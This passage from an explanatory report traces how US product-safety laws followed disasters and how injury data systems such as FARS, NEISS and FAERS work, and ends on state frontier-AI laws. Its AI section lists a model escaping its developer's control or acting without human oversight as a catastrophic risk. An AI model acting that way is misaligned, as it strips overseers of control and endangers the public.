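| GM ignition switch, 2014 | No | Yes, a minimum turning force | Victims' families, their lawyers, some senators | Higher fines and wider recall duties | 22 |

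How quickly a law follows a disaster doesn't seem to predict how strong the law is. The Firestone law came as quickly as the thalidomide law but did much less to control what companies could sell.

On August 9, 2000, Firestone recalled 14.4 million tires whose treads could peel off at speed. Many were on Ford Explorers, which tended to roll over when a tread came off. NHTSA eventually linked the tires to 271 deaths. Ford had already replaced the same kinds of tire in Saudi Arabia and several other countries without telling NHTSA, and no American rule had required it to. Birkland (2009) writes that mass-casualty events put pressure on politicians to "do something". Congress, weeks from an election, passed the TREAD Act that October.

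The Act made companies tell NHTSA about recalls abroad and send it regular figures on injury claims, complaints and warranty repairs. It also ordered the agency to update its tire standards, which dated from the 1960s, and to require a dashboard warning for underinflated tires. So the Firestone case led to some design mandates. But most of the law was about information, in line with the anger, which was mostly over what the two companies had known and kept to themselves.

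GM's faulty ignition switches showed that the reports required by that law help only if someone acts on them. In some small GM cars, the key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut power to the steering and brakes and stopped the airbags from inflating. GM recalled 2.6 million cars in early 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA had had some of the warning signs in its files for years. In 2007, an NHTSA official reviewed complaints and data that companies had submitted under the TREAD Act and recommended an investigation into airbags that had failed to inflate, but an agency panel decided against it.

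A rule for the switch would have been easy to write. It could have set how much force it must take to turn the key, as GM's own specification already did. An engineer approved the switch even though it fell short of that specification, and GM later changed the design without changing the part number, making the fault much harder to trace. Lawmakers could reasonably conclude that a missing standard wasn't the main problem. A bill for broader reform failed. In December 2015 Congress used a highway spending law to raise the maximum fine for a series of violations from $35 million to $105 million and to stop rental companies from renting out recalled cars before fixing them.

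### Vioxx and the limits of approval

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A trial published in 2000 showed more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller. The FDA could not order Merck to change the label, so it had to negotiate, and the new label did not appear until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after one of its own trials showed that long-term users had more heart attacks and strokes.

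Drugs already needed approval before sale, so no stricter pre-sale rule was on offer. The gap was in what the FDA could do once a drug was on sale. David Graham, a scientist at the agency, told Senator Charles Grassley's committee in November 2004 that the FDA was incapable of protecting the country from another Vioxx. Congress did not act until September 2007, when it gave the FDA power to order new studies and label changes for drugs already on the market.

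The timing had a lot to do with the FDA's funding. Its authority to charge companies fees was due to expire at the end of that month, and without a new law it would have had to lay off reviewers. In Kingdon's terms, this was a scheduled policy window, and it opened long after Vioxx had stopped being front-page news.

In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter traces the flaws in drug review to the 1992 fee law, which also made the FDA rule on applications within a set time, originally 12 months for an ordinary drug and six for a priority one. His research that year found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed his data. The 2007 law gave the FDA new powers but renewed the fees and deadlines, which suggests that a disaster can persuade Congress to strengthen a system without reconsidering its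 incentives.

### Cases that do not fit

The simple claim has trouble in both directions, because some disasters produce no law and some laws have no disaster.

In December 2008 a dike failed at the Kingston power plant in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash sludge. In *The End Game of Deregulation*, Steinzor and McGarity (2012) use the spill to explain why they think the twentieth-century pattern of crisis followed by reform had disappeared. They argue that regulated industries had come to dominate debate in Congress and the agencies more than ever before. "Disappeared" was too strong, because Congress had passed the toy law only months before the spill, and the Environmental Protection Agency issued its first national rule on coal ash disposal in December 2014, although six years was a long wait after a spill that size.

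The hazard of table saws and a working solution were both known for two decades, but there was never enough political support for a safety rule. The saws cause thousands of amputations a year, and since the early 2000s a company called SawStop has sold one that stops its blade almost instantly when it touches skin. Its inventor, Stephen Gass, asked the CPSC in 2003 to require that kind of protection, but the agency never finished the rule. The injuries happen one at a time in people's garages, the tool industry objected to the cost, and rivals might have had to pay Gass to use his patents.

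Other rules were adopted without a disaster. Congress required child-resistant packaging in 1970 in response to a steady number of toddler poisonings rather than a single event. The 1981 amendments, which made it harder for the CPSC to write rules, followed an election. Any theory of how safety law changes should also explain why it is sometimes loosened.

The 1906 food and drug law, the oldest in this history, is also hard to explain by a single cause. In *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, Law and Libecap (2004) tested three explanations: that the law served the public, that it served certain producers, and that officials and journalists used alarming information to get it passed. They concluded that all three played a part, and that the press and its allies in government mainly affected the timing.

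### Officials, chairmen and campaigners

Officials who knew from experience exactly what was wrong with the old law had a large advantage when a chance to change it came. Harvey Wiley, the government chemist most responsible for the 1906 Act, had expected offenders to comply once his chemists explained their violations, according to Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*. By 1933 his successors had decades of cases showing otherwise. When Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, asked the head of the FDA whether the law was adequate, he got a list of weaknesses, and drafting of a new law began within weeks of President Roosevelt's inauguration.

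The FDA could not legally spend public money on lobbying Congress, so it built an exhibition, the "Chamber of Horrors," of labels and advertisements for harmful or useless products that the agency had no power to act against. Among them was Banbar, the weed extract sold to diabetics. Industry spokesmen's loud attacks on the exhibition made it better known.

However, the toy law doesn't support the idea that regulators drive these changes. In fall 2007, the CPSC's acting chairman, Nancy Nord, opposed much of the Senate's reform bill, including its higher penalties, while consumer advocates wanted to give the agency more power. Testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee called the CPSC "the little agency that couldn't" and backed the bill.

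Committee chairmen decided whether anyone had to answer questions in public. Abraham Ribicoff's subcommittee had no authority over car safety legislation, which belonged to Warren Magnuson's Commerce Committee, but it could investigate. The Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022) counts 11 hearings, 46 witnesses and 1,600 pages of testimony in a year. When the administration proposed taking years to issue its first standards, Ribicoff asked whether the country would watch 50 million unregulated cars leave the factories in the meantime.

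Good hearings were not enough by themselves. In the summer of 1935 Representative Virgil Chapman, who chaired the House hearings on the drug bill, looked up what his industry witnesses sold and questioned them about it for 12 days. Cavers found the transcript lively, but newspapers hardly covered the hearings and the industry got most of what it wanted. By contrast, the television networks covered Ribicoff's hearing with GM's president live.

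Consumer groups could hurt a bill as well as help it. Consumers' Research, the most militant group of the 1930s, condemned the drug bill as too weak and tried to have Copeland removed as chairman of the hearings because he gave paid health talks on a yeast company's radio program. According to Cavers, this led liberal groups to think the bill was lost, so they did little to prevent much worse amendments later. The national women's organizations were disappointed by the same compromises but worked harder. They had no disaster to point to for four of the five years, and in 1937 fourteen of them prepared a joint criticism of the Senate's version. Cavers, who admitted his bias, called their work "intelligent, persistent, and effective".

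Danny Keysar's parents also kept campaigning, and in 1999 they helped Illinois pass a law against selling recalled children's products. When toy safety became national news in 2007, Kids In Danger already had a proposal that lawmakers could adopt.

### Injury lawyers

Lawsuits can uncover a defect that regulators have missed, as happened with GM's ignition switch. Lance Cooper, a lawyer in Georgia, represented the parents of Brooke Melton, who died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010. An engineer he hired compared the switch from her car with a newer one and found that GM had changed the part. GM settled the case in 2013 and began the recall five months later.

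But a lawyer's duty is to a client, which is sometimes a reason to keep quiet. In 2001 the New York Times reported that several injury lawyers and a safety consultant had noticed a pattern of Firestone tire failures in 1996 and not told NHTSA for four years. They feared that the agency would investigate, find nothing and weaken their clients' cases. Secret settlements compensate the family but also keep other drivers from learning about the danger.

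*Larsen v. General Motors* (1968) is the best-known court decision on car design from this period. Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Corvair when it hit another car head-on, and the steering column struck him in the head. He claimed that a better design would have reduced his injuries, not that the column had caused the crash. GM argued that it had no duty to design a car that was safe in a crash. Another federal appeals court had accepted that argument in the spring of 1966, saying that collisions are not part of a car's intended purpose. The court in Larsen's case rejected it, reasoning that crashes are foreseeable, so a carmaker must take reasonable care not to expose people to unreasonable risk in one.

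Congress acted on crashworthiness before the courts did, though some people tell the history as though the courts forced it to act. The 1966 Act already defined safety to include protection in a crash, and the judges in *Larsen* later treated the Act as adding to the common law. Their decision mattered afterwards because it let juries require more than the federal minimum.

### Insurers

Insurers pay for crashes, so they know about dangerous products early and have a reason to want fewer of them, but they did not always use what they knew. Weingroff recounts Nader's claim in *Unsafe at Any Speed* that insurers had long known about unsafe designs and that carmakers had confidentially reimbursed them for some claims. In July 1998, State Farm researcher Sam Boyden sent NHTSA a list of 21 Firestone tread failures, but the agency did nothing with it for almost two years.

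Insurers have been more useful when they did their own testing or went to court. In 1959 they founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which mainly supported programs aimed at drivers for its first ten years. In 1969 William Haddon left the government to run it and turned it towards research on vehicles. Since 1995 the institute has published the results of its own crash tests, in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier. Carmakers redesigned their vehicles to earn better ratings, although no law required them to pass. This worked because buyers could compare models and anybody can understand a crash test result.

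The court case concerned automatic protection, meaning airbags or belts that fasten themselves. NHTSA had ordered carmakers to install one or the other, but cancelled the order in 1981, under the Reagan administration. State Farm sued. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not properly justified the cancellation, and the government issued a new requirement the next year. The ruling and the new requirement came about because a company with money at stake and good lawyers had read the agency's reasoning closely, not because of a disaster.

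### Standards bodies and companies that wanted one rule

Standards bodies rarely campaign for a law, but their standards can make one much easier to write, as ASTM's did for toys in 2008. Congress could also copy what large retailers were doing. By December 2007 Wal-Mart, Toys "R" Us and Target were hiring outside inspectors in China, according to Star Tribune's *Playing it safe on toys from China* (2007), though no federal law required it. In the tire and switch cases, lawmakers most wanted to change how quickly companies admit a defect, and no equally convenient standard covered that.

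Companies sometimes ask for regulation. In September 2007, the New York Times reported that makers of toys, cars, fireworks and other products were calling for federal rules that some of them had fought for years (Lipton and Harris, reposted by CorpWatch as *In Turnaround, Industries Seek Regulations*). The Pump Handle (2007), a public health blog, quotes the reporters' explanation. Cheap imports were undercutting companies that followed voluntary standards. The companies also wanted to head off lawsuits and strict state laws, and they expected Democrats to gain power and pass something worse.

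State laws threatened the toy industry. Toy recalls had risen from 37 in 2003 to 120 in 2007, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *States lead feds in toy safety* (2008) describes states acting before Congress did. Big chains could pass the cost of new tests back to manufacturers, while small shops and toy makers feared the cost would ruin them. The Toy Industry Association lobbied for federal legislation to prevent what Industry Today's *Toy Stories* calls the "proliferation" of differing state rules.

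The Consumer Federation of America argued that broad preemption would stop states from responding to new dangers faster than Congress or the CPSC could, and that the industry had produced no evidence for its complaints about the cost of 50 different state laws. Congress compromised by setting national limits, letting state attorneys general enforce them, and barring the CPSC from widening preemption through its own regulations.

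A company that obtains a federal standard may get more protection from lawsuits than Congress seemed to promise. The 1966 car law left room for state lawsuits, but in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a driver could not sue Honda for leaving an airbag out of a 1987 Accord, because the federal rule deliberately let carmakers choose among types of restraint.

The law professor Roderick Hills argues in *Against Preemption* (2007) that the companies' fear of state law is useful because it can push Congress to take up awkward subjects it tends to avoid. A consumer group usually cannot force such a subject onto the agenda, but a national business facing strict rules in several states has the motive and the lobbyists to do so. Its request for one federal rule then starts a public argument about how strict that rule should be. Hills therefore wants courts to be slow to find that federal law displaces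 state law. The toy law fits his argument closely, but the 1938 drug law fits it poorly because the industry mostly tried to narrow a bill it expected to pass in some form. Cavers thought drug makers did not try to defeat the bill outright because they feared losing their customers' trust.

### What seven cases can show

In the table, a bill was already under way before each of the four events that led mainly to rules before sale, but before none of the other three. In all four, there was also an existing test or written standard to borrow, and by the end the industry either wanted a federal law or expected to lose. A determined sponsor and heavy press coverage appear in almost every row, so they cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

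The match in the table is weak evidence that having a bill made a difference. There are 35 ways to choose four events out of seven, so if having a bill made no difference, a perfect split would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But that figure deserves very little trust. The seven events are famous largely because Congress responded to them, and the table's entries depend on judgments made with the outcomes already known. The Firestone law also ordered new tire rules, and if that counts as a design mandate, the split is no longer perfect.

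The outcomes may instead depend on when the events happened. The three oldest events all led to rules before sale, but only one of the four recent ones did. Steinzor and McGarity might say that industry had grown stronger. The early laws may also have worked. By 2000, tires already had to meet federal standards and drugs needed approval, so the remaining failures more often involved how companies and regulators handled bad news after sale. Toys in 2007 were the exception partly because nobody outside the company had to test them.

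A fairer test would begin with a list of dangerous products drawn up by someone who did not know which ones led to laws. Birkland's *After Disaster* did something similar for earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, comparing events of the same kind to see which got attention. The product list would have to include table saws and the portable cribs of the 1990s, along with many cases that never made the news. Someone who did not know the outcomes would then record whether a bill and a workable test existed at the time of the first deaths.

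## What injury records and tests did the rules rest on?

Most of the national systems that now count injuries did not exist when Congress passed the first safety laws. In 1937 the FDA traced the victims of Elixir Sulfanilamide bottle by bottle, and in the 1960s the evidence for safer cars came largely from the Cornell team's files on rural crashes. The government built its permanent systems later, usually to carry out a new law.

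An injury count means little without a denominator, the number of miles, prescriptions or products the injuries are spread over. Ten deaths among a thousand cribs would be a catastrophe, but ten among 10 million might have nothing to do with the cribs. The table gives the best available denominator for each system.

| System | Started | Main law it serves | What it records | Denominator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
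| FAERS | 1969 | Drug amendments, 1962 | Suspected drug reactions that somebody reports | None |
| NEISS | 1971 | Consumer Product Safety Act, 1972 | Injuries treated at a sample of emergency rooms | Population, but not products in use |
| FARS | 1975 | Car safety act, 1966 | Every fatal crash on a public road | Miles driven |
| Early warning reports | 2003 | TREAD Act, 2000 | Claims and complaints received by carmakers | Vehicles made |
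| Sentinel | 2009 (pilot) | FDA Amendments Act, 2007 | Insurance and medical records | Patients who filled the prescription |
| SaferProducts.gov | 2011 | CPSIA, 2008 | Complaints from the public | None |

So the laws mostly led to the records. The last three systems came from laws that followed the Firestone, Vioxx and toy scandals. The hospital sample is a partial exception. *The NEISS Sample (Design and Implementation) from 1979 to 1996* (Schroeder and Ault, 2001) reports that the FDA's Bureau of Product Safety began recruiting hospitals in May 1971, and that the CPSC took over the system when it opened in July 1973. But the FDA already had laws on toys and household poisons to enforce by then.

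### Counting every road death

The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) is a census of every crash on a public road in which somebody dies within 30 days, so it has no sampling error. Analysts in each state build the record from the police report, the death certificate, vehicle and license files and any blood tests. They code details such as the car's model, the point of impact and whether each person wore a seat belt.

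Traffic crashes killed 50,894 people in 1966 and 40,901 in 2023, a fall of about a fifth. Americans drove far more in 2023, so the death rate fell further, by 77%, from 5.50 to 1.26 per 100 million miles. The rate is partly an estimate, even though the deaths are a full count, because the Federal Highway Administration estimates miles driven from traffic counts and other state data.

Mashaw and Harfst note that NHTSA, in its own research, attributed much of the fall in the rate to factors other than safety technology, so the decline alone doesn't show how much the 1966 Act achieved.

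FARS also omits any crash in which a seat belt saved the only person who would have died. Statisticians get around this by comparing two people in the same car. Suppose that when neither front-seat occupant wears a belt, 100 drivers die for every 100 passengers, and when only the driver wears one, 55 drivers die for every 100 passengers. The passengers are unbelted in both groups, so their deaths indicate how severe the crashes were, and the belt has cut the driver's risk of death by 45%. NHTSA uses this figure for front-seat belts in cars. The method depends on the police recording belt use correctly, and a survivor who broke the law by not wearing a belt has a reason to lie about it.

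### From 30 hospital cases to a national estimate

Emergency rooms treat too many injuries for the CPSC to count them all, so the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) uses a sample. According to CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions*, emergency staff note how a patient got hurt, and at the end of each day a hospital coordinator reads the records and selects the relevant ones. The coordinator codes the product, the diagnosis, the body part and the patient's age, and adds a short description. The software rejects impossible entries, such as a concussion of the foot, and the CPSC's analysts can start looking at the cases the same day.

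Each sampled hospital represents others of its type. CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information* divides 4,723 hospitals into children's hospitals and four groups by size, then takes a random sample from each. A hospital's basic weight is the number of hospitals in its group divided by the number sampled from that group. The hospital numbers in this table are real, but the injuries and the toy catapult that causes them are invented.

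| Hospital group | Nationwide | In sample | Weight | Cases seen | Estimated injuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children's | 65 | 8 | 8.1 | 8 | 65 |
| Small | 2,984 | 43 | 69.4 | 4 | 278 |
| Medium | 860 | 26 | 33.1 | 6 | 198 |
| Large | 528 | 12 | 44.0 | 5 | 220 |
| Very large | 286 | 11 | 26.0 | 7 | 182 |
| Total | 4,723 | 100 | | 30 | 943 |

The 30 cases produce a national estimate of 943 injuries. The four children who went to small hospitals together add more than four times as much to that estimate as the eight who went to children's hospitals. One more child at a small hospital in the sample would have raised the estimate by 69.

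The CPSC adjusts these weights each year for changes in the number of emergency visits, and each month for hospitals that fail to report. The monthly adjustment can be large. In October 1979, only 25 of the 38 small hospitals then in the sample took part, so the weight of each participating hospital rose from 102 to 155.

The CPSC would not publish the catapult figure. It publishes only estimates that are at least 1,200, draw on at least 20 cases, and have a standard error of no more than a third of the estimate. A hazard like the Travel-Lite crib's, which killed a handful of babies over several years, is much too rare to meet those thresholds. But the agency's analysts also read individual cases for signs of new dangers, and a single alarming case can matter to them whatever its statistical weight.

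Even a solid injury estimate doesn't measure how dangerous a product is. Yang converts the 2023 nursery estimate into 327 injuries per 100,000 children under five, but that rate is per child, not per product. High chairs were associated with about 14,200 injuries that year and portable baby swings with about 2,200. The two would be about equally dangerous per hour of use if children spent about six and a half times as many hours in high chairs, but nobody collects data on those hours.

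An injury "associated with" a product was also not necessarily caused by it. The CPSC's general figure for nursery equipment in 2023 was 90,039 injuries, about 50% higher than Yang's, which covers only children under five and leaves out incidental cases. The product code can be wrong too, so the CPSC's epidemiologists sometimes check it against the actual product, as Tark (2026) did for scooters in *Micromobility Products-Related Deaths, Injuries, and Hazard Patterns*.

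To learn what went wrong, somebody has to interview the family or look at the product. Of about 450,000 product cases a year, CPSC selects around 7,000 for follow-up and completes investigations of 750. Another 2,950 completed investigations start from death certificates, news stories, complaints and similar sources. So most of the detail an engineer would need to write a rule comes from roughly 3,700 cases a year.

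Congress and the CPSC have not always funded a good sample of hospitals. According to Schroeder and Ault, the 1978 plan called for 130 hospitals, but the agency put only 74 in place. Budget cuts reduced the sample to 64 in 1984, and it did not recover until 1991, when it grew to 91.

### Suspected drug reactions

The 1962 amendments made companies report what happened to patients after a drug was approved. The FDA's database of suspected reactions, later called the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), goes back to 1969. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients, but a manufacturer that receives a report must pass it on to the FDA. The FDA's Suranjan De, in *Reporting and Public Viewing of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)*, counts more than 24 million reports up to March 2022.

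People can report a reaction without showing that the drug caused it. Some reports are duplicates, others lack basic facts, and publicity or a class action can prompt many reports at once. The drugs with the most reports are therefore mainly those that are widely used or in the news.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, worked out a better way to search, using British reports. The proportional reporting ratio compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction with the same share for all other drugs. Here are invented numbers for a drug and liver failure:

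| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,000 | d = 398,000 | 400,000 |

The formula is [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]. For this drug, it is 3% divided by 0.5%, or 6, which means liver failure makes up six times as large a share of this drug's reports as of other drugs' reports.

*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* applies a common set of thresholds: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, a chi-squared statistic (a check against chance) of at least 4, and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. The interval here runs from about 4.2 to 8.6 and the chi-squared statistic is over 100, so the drug is flagged for investigation.

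But 6 is not the drug's risk, or even its relative risk, because the formula leaves out the number of people who took the drug. If doctors reported every case, the rate of liver failure was 30 per 100,000 if 100,000 people took the drug and 1 per 100,000 if 3 million did, but the ratio is 6 in both cases.

The ratio can also change when the danger hasn't. If a television program prompts another 1,000 patients to report nausea, liver failure becomes 30 reports out of 2,000, or 1.5%, and the ratio drops to 3, although the risk of liver failure is the same. The method would also fail to detect the danger of a drug that doubles the rate of every reaction, because reports of everything would double, the shares would stay the same, and the ratio would be 1.

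According to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, a 2012 review, the underlying problem is that voluntary reports contain no information about people who took the drug and stayed well. The ratio is still worth computing because it is easy to calculate and reduces millions of reports to a list short enough to read. The European Medicines Agency uses it to screen its database, according to an agency guideline. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to do "bi-weekly" screening of its reports, and in 2016 Congress dropped the fixed interval, according to the FDA.

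### Counting the patients who stayed well

The FDA's Sentinel system covers patients who took a drug and stayed well, as well as those who fell ill. The 2007 law that followed Vioxx ordered the agency to build a system that could search the health records of 100 million people by 2012. Insurers and hospital systems keep their own records in a common format. The FDA sends each of them the same program, they run it, and they send back totals. Since an insurer knows everyone who filled a prescription, the FDA can divide the number who fell ill by the number who took the drug.

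After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received far more reports of serious bleeding for it than for warfarin, the drug it was meant to replace. Warfarin had been causing bleeding for more than half a century, so doctors probably saw little reason to report another case. When the FDA used the Sentinel pilot to compare new users of each drug, it found that bleeding was no more common on dabigatran.

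The first comparison did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients found that dabigatran did cause more major bleeding in the gut than warfarin, but less in the brain and fewer deaths, so the alarming reports were wrong about the overall danger.

Sentinel also has gaps. A claim shows that a patient collected the pills but not whether they took them, and insurers often don't learn why someone died. Still, Congress built Sentinel into the FDA's powers. Under the 2007 law, the agency can make a company run a new safety study only if it finds that the reports and Sentinel would not be enough to settle the question.

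### What carmakers must hand over

The TREAD Act's early warning reports began in 2003. Every three months, larger manufacturers tell NHTSA about each claim that a defect killed or injured somebody. They also send counts of property damage claims, complaints, warranty repairs and reports from their own field staff, sorted by model, year and part of the vehicle. Because manufacturers report how many vehicles they made, NHTSA can calculate complaints per thousand cars, but it can't tell how far the cars have been driven.

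The weak point is that companies can sort similar cases differently. If a switch fails and the airbag then does not inflate, one company may file the case under airbags and another under the electrical system, which can hide a pattern. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA did not verify that makers' early warning data were complete and accurate. Outsiders can't easily check the data either, because NHTSA publishes the death and injury claims but treats warranty claims, complaints and field reports as confidential.

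These reports exist mainly to trigger recalls, and Mashaw and Harfst say that recalls have no demonstrable overall effect on road safety, even though in some recent years they have covered more vehicles than the industry sold new. Individual recalls can still save lives. GM's faulty ignition switch killed people who would have lived if the company had recalled it earlier. But failed parts cause a small share of all crashes, so even a perfect warning system could lower the national death rate only slightly.

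### SaferProducts.gov and the duty to keep quiet

Since March 2011, anyone has been able to report a dangerous household product at SaferProducts.gov. The CPSC normally sends the report to the company within five business days and publishes it ten business days after that, with any comments the company wants published. A company can ask the agency to correct or remove a report that is materially inaccurate. The CPSC does not guarantee that reports are accurate, and it does not know how many satisfied owners each product has.

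This was a real change, because section 6(b) of the CPSC's 1972 Act puts an unusual restriction on the agency. Before releasing information that would let the public identify a manufacturer, the CPSC must normally give the company 15 days' notice and a chance to comment, and must take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and its release fair. A 1981 amendment also generally barred the agency from disclosing what companies tell it about their own hazardous products unless the company agrees, the agency has taken formal action or settled on a remedy, or it finds that public safety requires disclosure. Congress exempted the public's reports on the website from section 6(b), but the restriction still covers most of what the CPSC knows. Even Yang's statistical report, which covers types of product and not brands, has a stamp on each page clearing it for release under the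 section.

Companies have a fair case for some protection, since a false rumor about a stroller could ruin a small firm before anyone checked it. But an accidental release showed that this protection also kept parents from seeing safety information the CPSC already had. Between 2017 and 2019 the agency mishandled the personal information of about 30,000 people, according to a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026). It wrongly sent some records to Consumer Reports, whose reporters used them to link more than 30 infant deaths to one inclined sleeper, the Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play. In April 2019 Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million of the sleepers.

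### Tests that connect a design to an injury

None of these systems can show a manufacturer what to build. That requires linking a product feature to injuries, and injury records can establish that link only after the feature is on sale. Garrett could measure the benefit of stronger door locks because only half the industry's cars on the road had them. Decades later, NHTSA used crash records to show that electronic stability control prevented about a third of single-vehicle crashes in cars and more than half in sport utility vehicles. It then required the system, but Mashaw and Harfst say the rule mostly codified what the industry was already doing.

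Engineers need a test that can predict injuries from a design that nobody has sold yet. A crash dummy takes measurements but can't be hurt, so someone must know beforehand which readings correspond to a broken skull. Researchers at Wayne State University in Detroit worked that out for the head partly by dropping cadavers' heads onto hard surfaces. Their results led to the head injury score in the car-seat standard.

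The score is the average deceleration during an impact, in multiples of gravity, raised to the power 2.5 and then multiplied by the length of the impact in seconds. Engineers use whichever stretch of the impact gives the highest result. A steady 60 times gravity for 0.036 seconds scores about 1,004, just over the limit of 1,000. If the head loses the same speed in half the time, at 120 times gravity for 0.018 seconds, it scores about 2,840.

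A crash-test dummy also reflects its designers' assumptions about whose body matters. General Motors developed the standard adult dummy, the Hybrid III, in the 1970s to represent an average man, and the small female version is largely a scaled-down copy. In November 2025 the Transportation Department unveiled the THOR-05F, which engineers designed from data on women's bodies. Carmakers won't have to meet requirements based on it until NHTSA writes it into a standard.

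The simplest instrument is probably the small-parts gauge, which the CPSC adopted in 1979. It is a cylinder 1.25 inches wide with a sloping floor, between 1 and 2.25 inches deep, and it roughly matches the throat of a small child. If a toy for children under three, or a piece that breaks off it in testing, fits inside the cylinder, the toy is illegal. A shopkeeper could run the test, and any two people would get the same result.

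Injury records showed that the cylinder test wasn't quite right. Children had choked on balls too wide to fit in the cylinder, because a round object can seal the airway completely. In 1994 Congress banned balls under 1.75 inches across in toys for children under three.

Good records and a good test still don't guarantee a rule, as the CPSC's abandoned table saw standard shows.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

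The hospital sample has had the most disruption. Since 2000 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had paid for NEISS hospitals to record all injuries, not just those involving products. That program ended in April 2025 after the CDC fired staff, and the hospitals stopped collecting data on car crashes, falls, adverse drug effects and work injuries. An unnamed source told Carrier Management (2025) that this would cut the data by 20% to 65%. Sharon Gilmartin of the Safe States Alliance, an injury prevention group, said the CDC's databases now existed "in name only", according to Axios' *Accidental death data threatened by Trump CDC cuts* (2025).

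In July 2026 the CPSC announced a replacement for NEISS called NEISS-R. By then only about 70 hospitals were taking part in NEISS, and 14 states had none, according to CPSC (2026). All else being equal, a sample of 70 hospitals gives margins of error about 20% wider than a sample of 100. NEISS-R would use electronic health records instead of coordinators reading files, cover all 50 states and be fully in effect by early 2027. A larger sample, collected faster, would fix some weaknesses of the old system.

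Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* that the CPSC was pressing hospitals to give a contractor, Konza Health, the names, addresses and diagnoses of all their emergency patients, including people whose injuries had nothing to do with a product. Konza described participation as "mandatory". The old system told hospitals not to send names, and Senator Markey's office argued in its letter that names were needed in fewer than 1% of cases, for follow-up interviews. Robles (2026) reported in *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* that by late August the agency was assuring hospitals that the program was voluntary. The CPSC says the contractor will remove identifying details where possible before the data reach the agency.

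Griffin (2026), in *Modernization or Misstep?* for the Consumer Federation of America, supports updating NEISS but worries that the CPSC is alienating the hospitals it depends on. That is a statistical problem as well as a political one, because the weighting relies on the sampled hospitals resembling the ones they represent, which is harder to believe if many refuse and the willing ones are different. The switch will also break the historical series. Unless the agency runs both systems side by side for a while, nobody will be able to tell whether a jump in crib injuries in 2027 came from the cribs or from the new method.

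The FDA's change has gone more smoothly. On March 11, 2026 it replaced FAERS with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which at launch covered vaccines, cosmetics and animal food as well as drugs. The agency planned to add medical devices, human food and tobacco by the end of May. The FDA says its seven old databases handled about 6 million reports a year and cost $37 million to run, and that it now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. Researchers should be able to spot a cluster of reports months earlier, but they still won't know how many people took the drug.

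## What must a frontier AI developer do before releasing a model?

A company that wants to release a frontier model in the United States must publish a report about it, and a large company must also follow a safety plan it writes itself. These duties come from a California law, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. Congress has not passed one. Companies do not need anyone's permission to release a model, and the federal government reviews a model before release only if the developer agrees.

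### Who the state laws cover

All three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. The laws don't cover a model trained with fewer, however capable it is. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that only a few companies met both tests in the summer of 2026, but the number could rise quickly by 2030.

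The laws deal with "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

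A developer therefore doesn't have to assess harms that build up one person at a time, as road deaths do. Even the 105 deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide might not have counted as a single incident, because they happened in separate households.

### One release, step by step

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue plans to release a new model in Illinois in the spring of 2028, when every part of that state's law will apply. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it has to do the following:

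1. The company publishes a "frontier AI framework". This explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does if one could, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
2. It files a yearly statement with the state's emergency management agency and pays a share of the cost of running the law.
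3. It assesses the model by the methods in its framework, and reviews the results when deciding whether to release the model or use it extensively inside the company.
4. On or before the day of release, it publishes a transparency report. This covers the model's intended uses and any restrictions, and summarizes the risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.
5. Afterwards it reports serious incidents, sends the state regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models, and hires an outside auditor once a year.

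A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in Illinois without a yearly statement. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the agency cannot reject a company because its model is dangerous. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year.

The Act also sets no maximum level of risk for releasing a model. Under the Act, the company could find that its model helps people build weapons, publish a summary of that finding and still release the model, provided its own framework allowed it. If the framework prohibited the release, doing so would break the law.

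### A standard that the company writes

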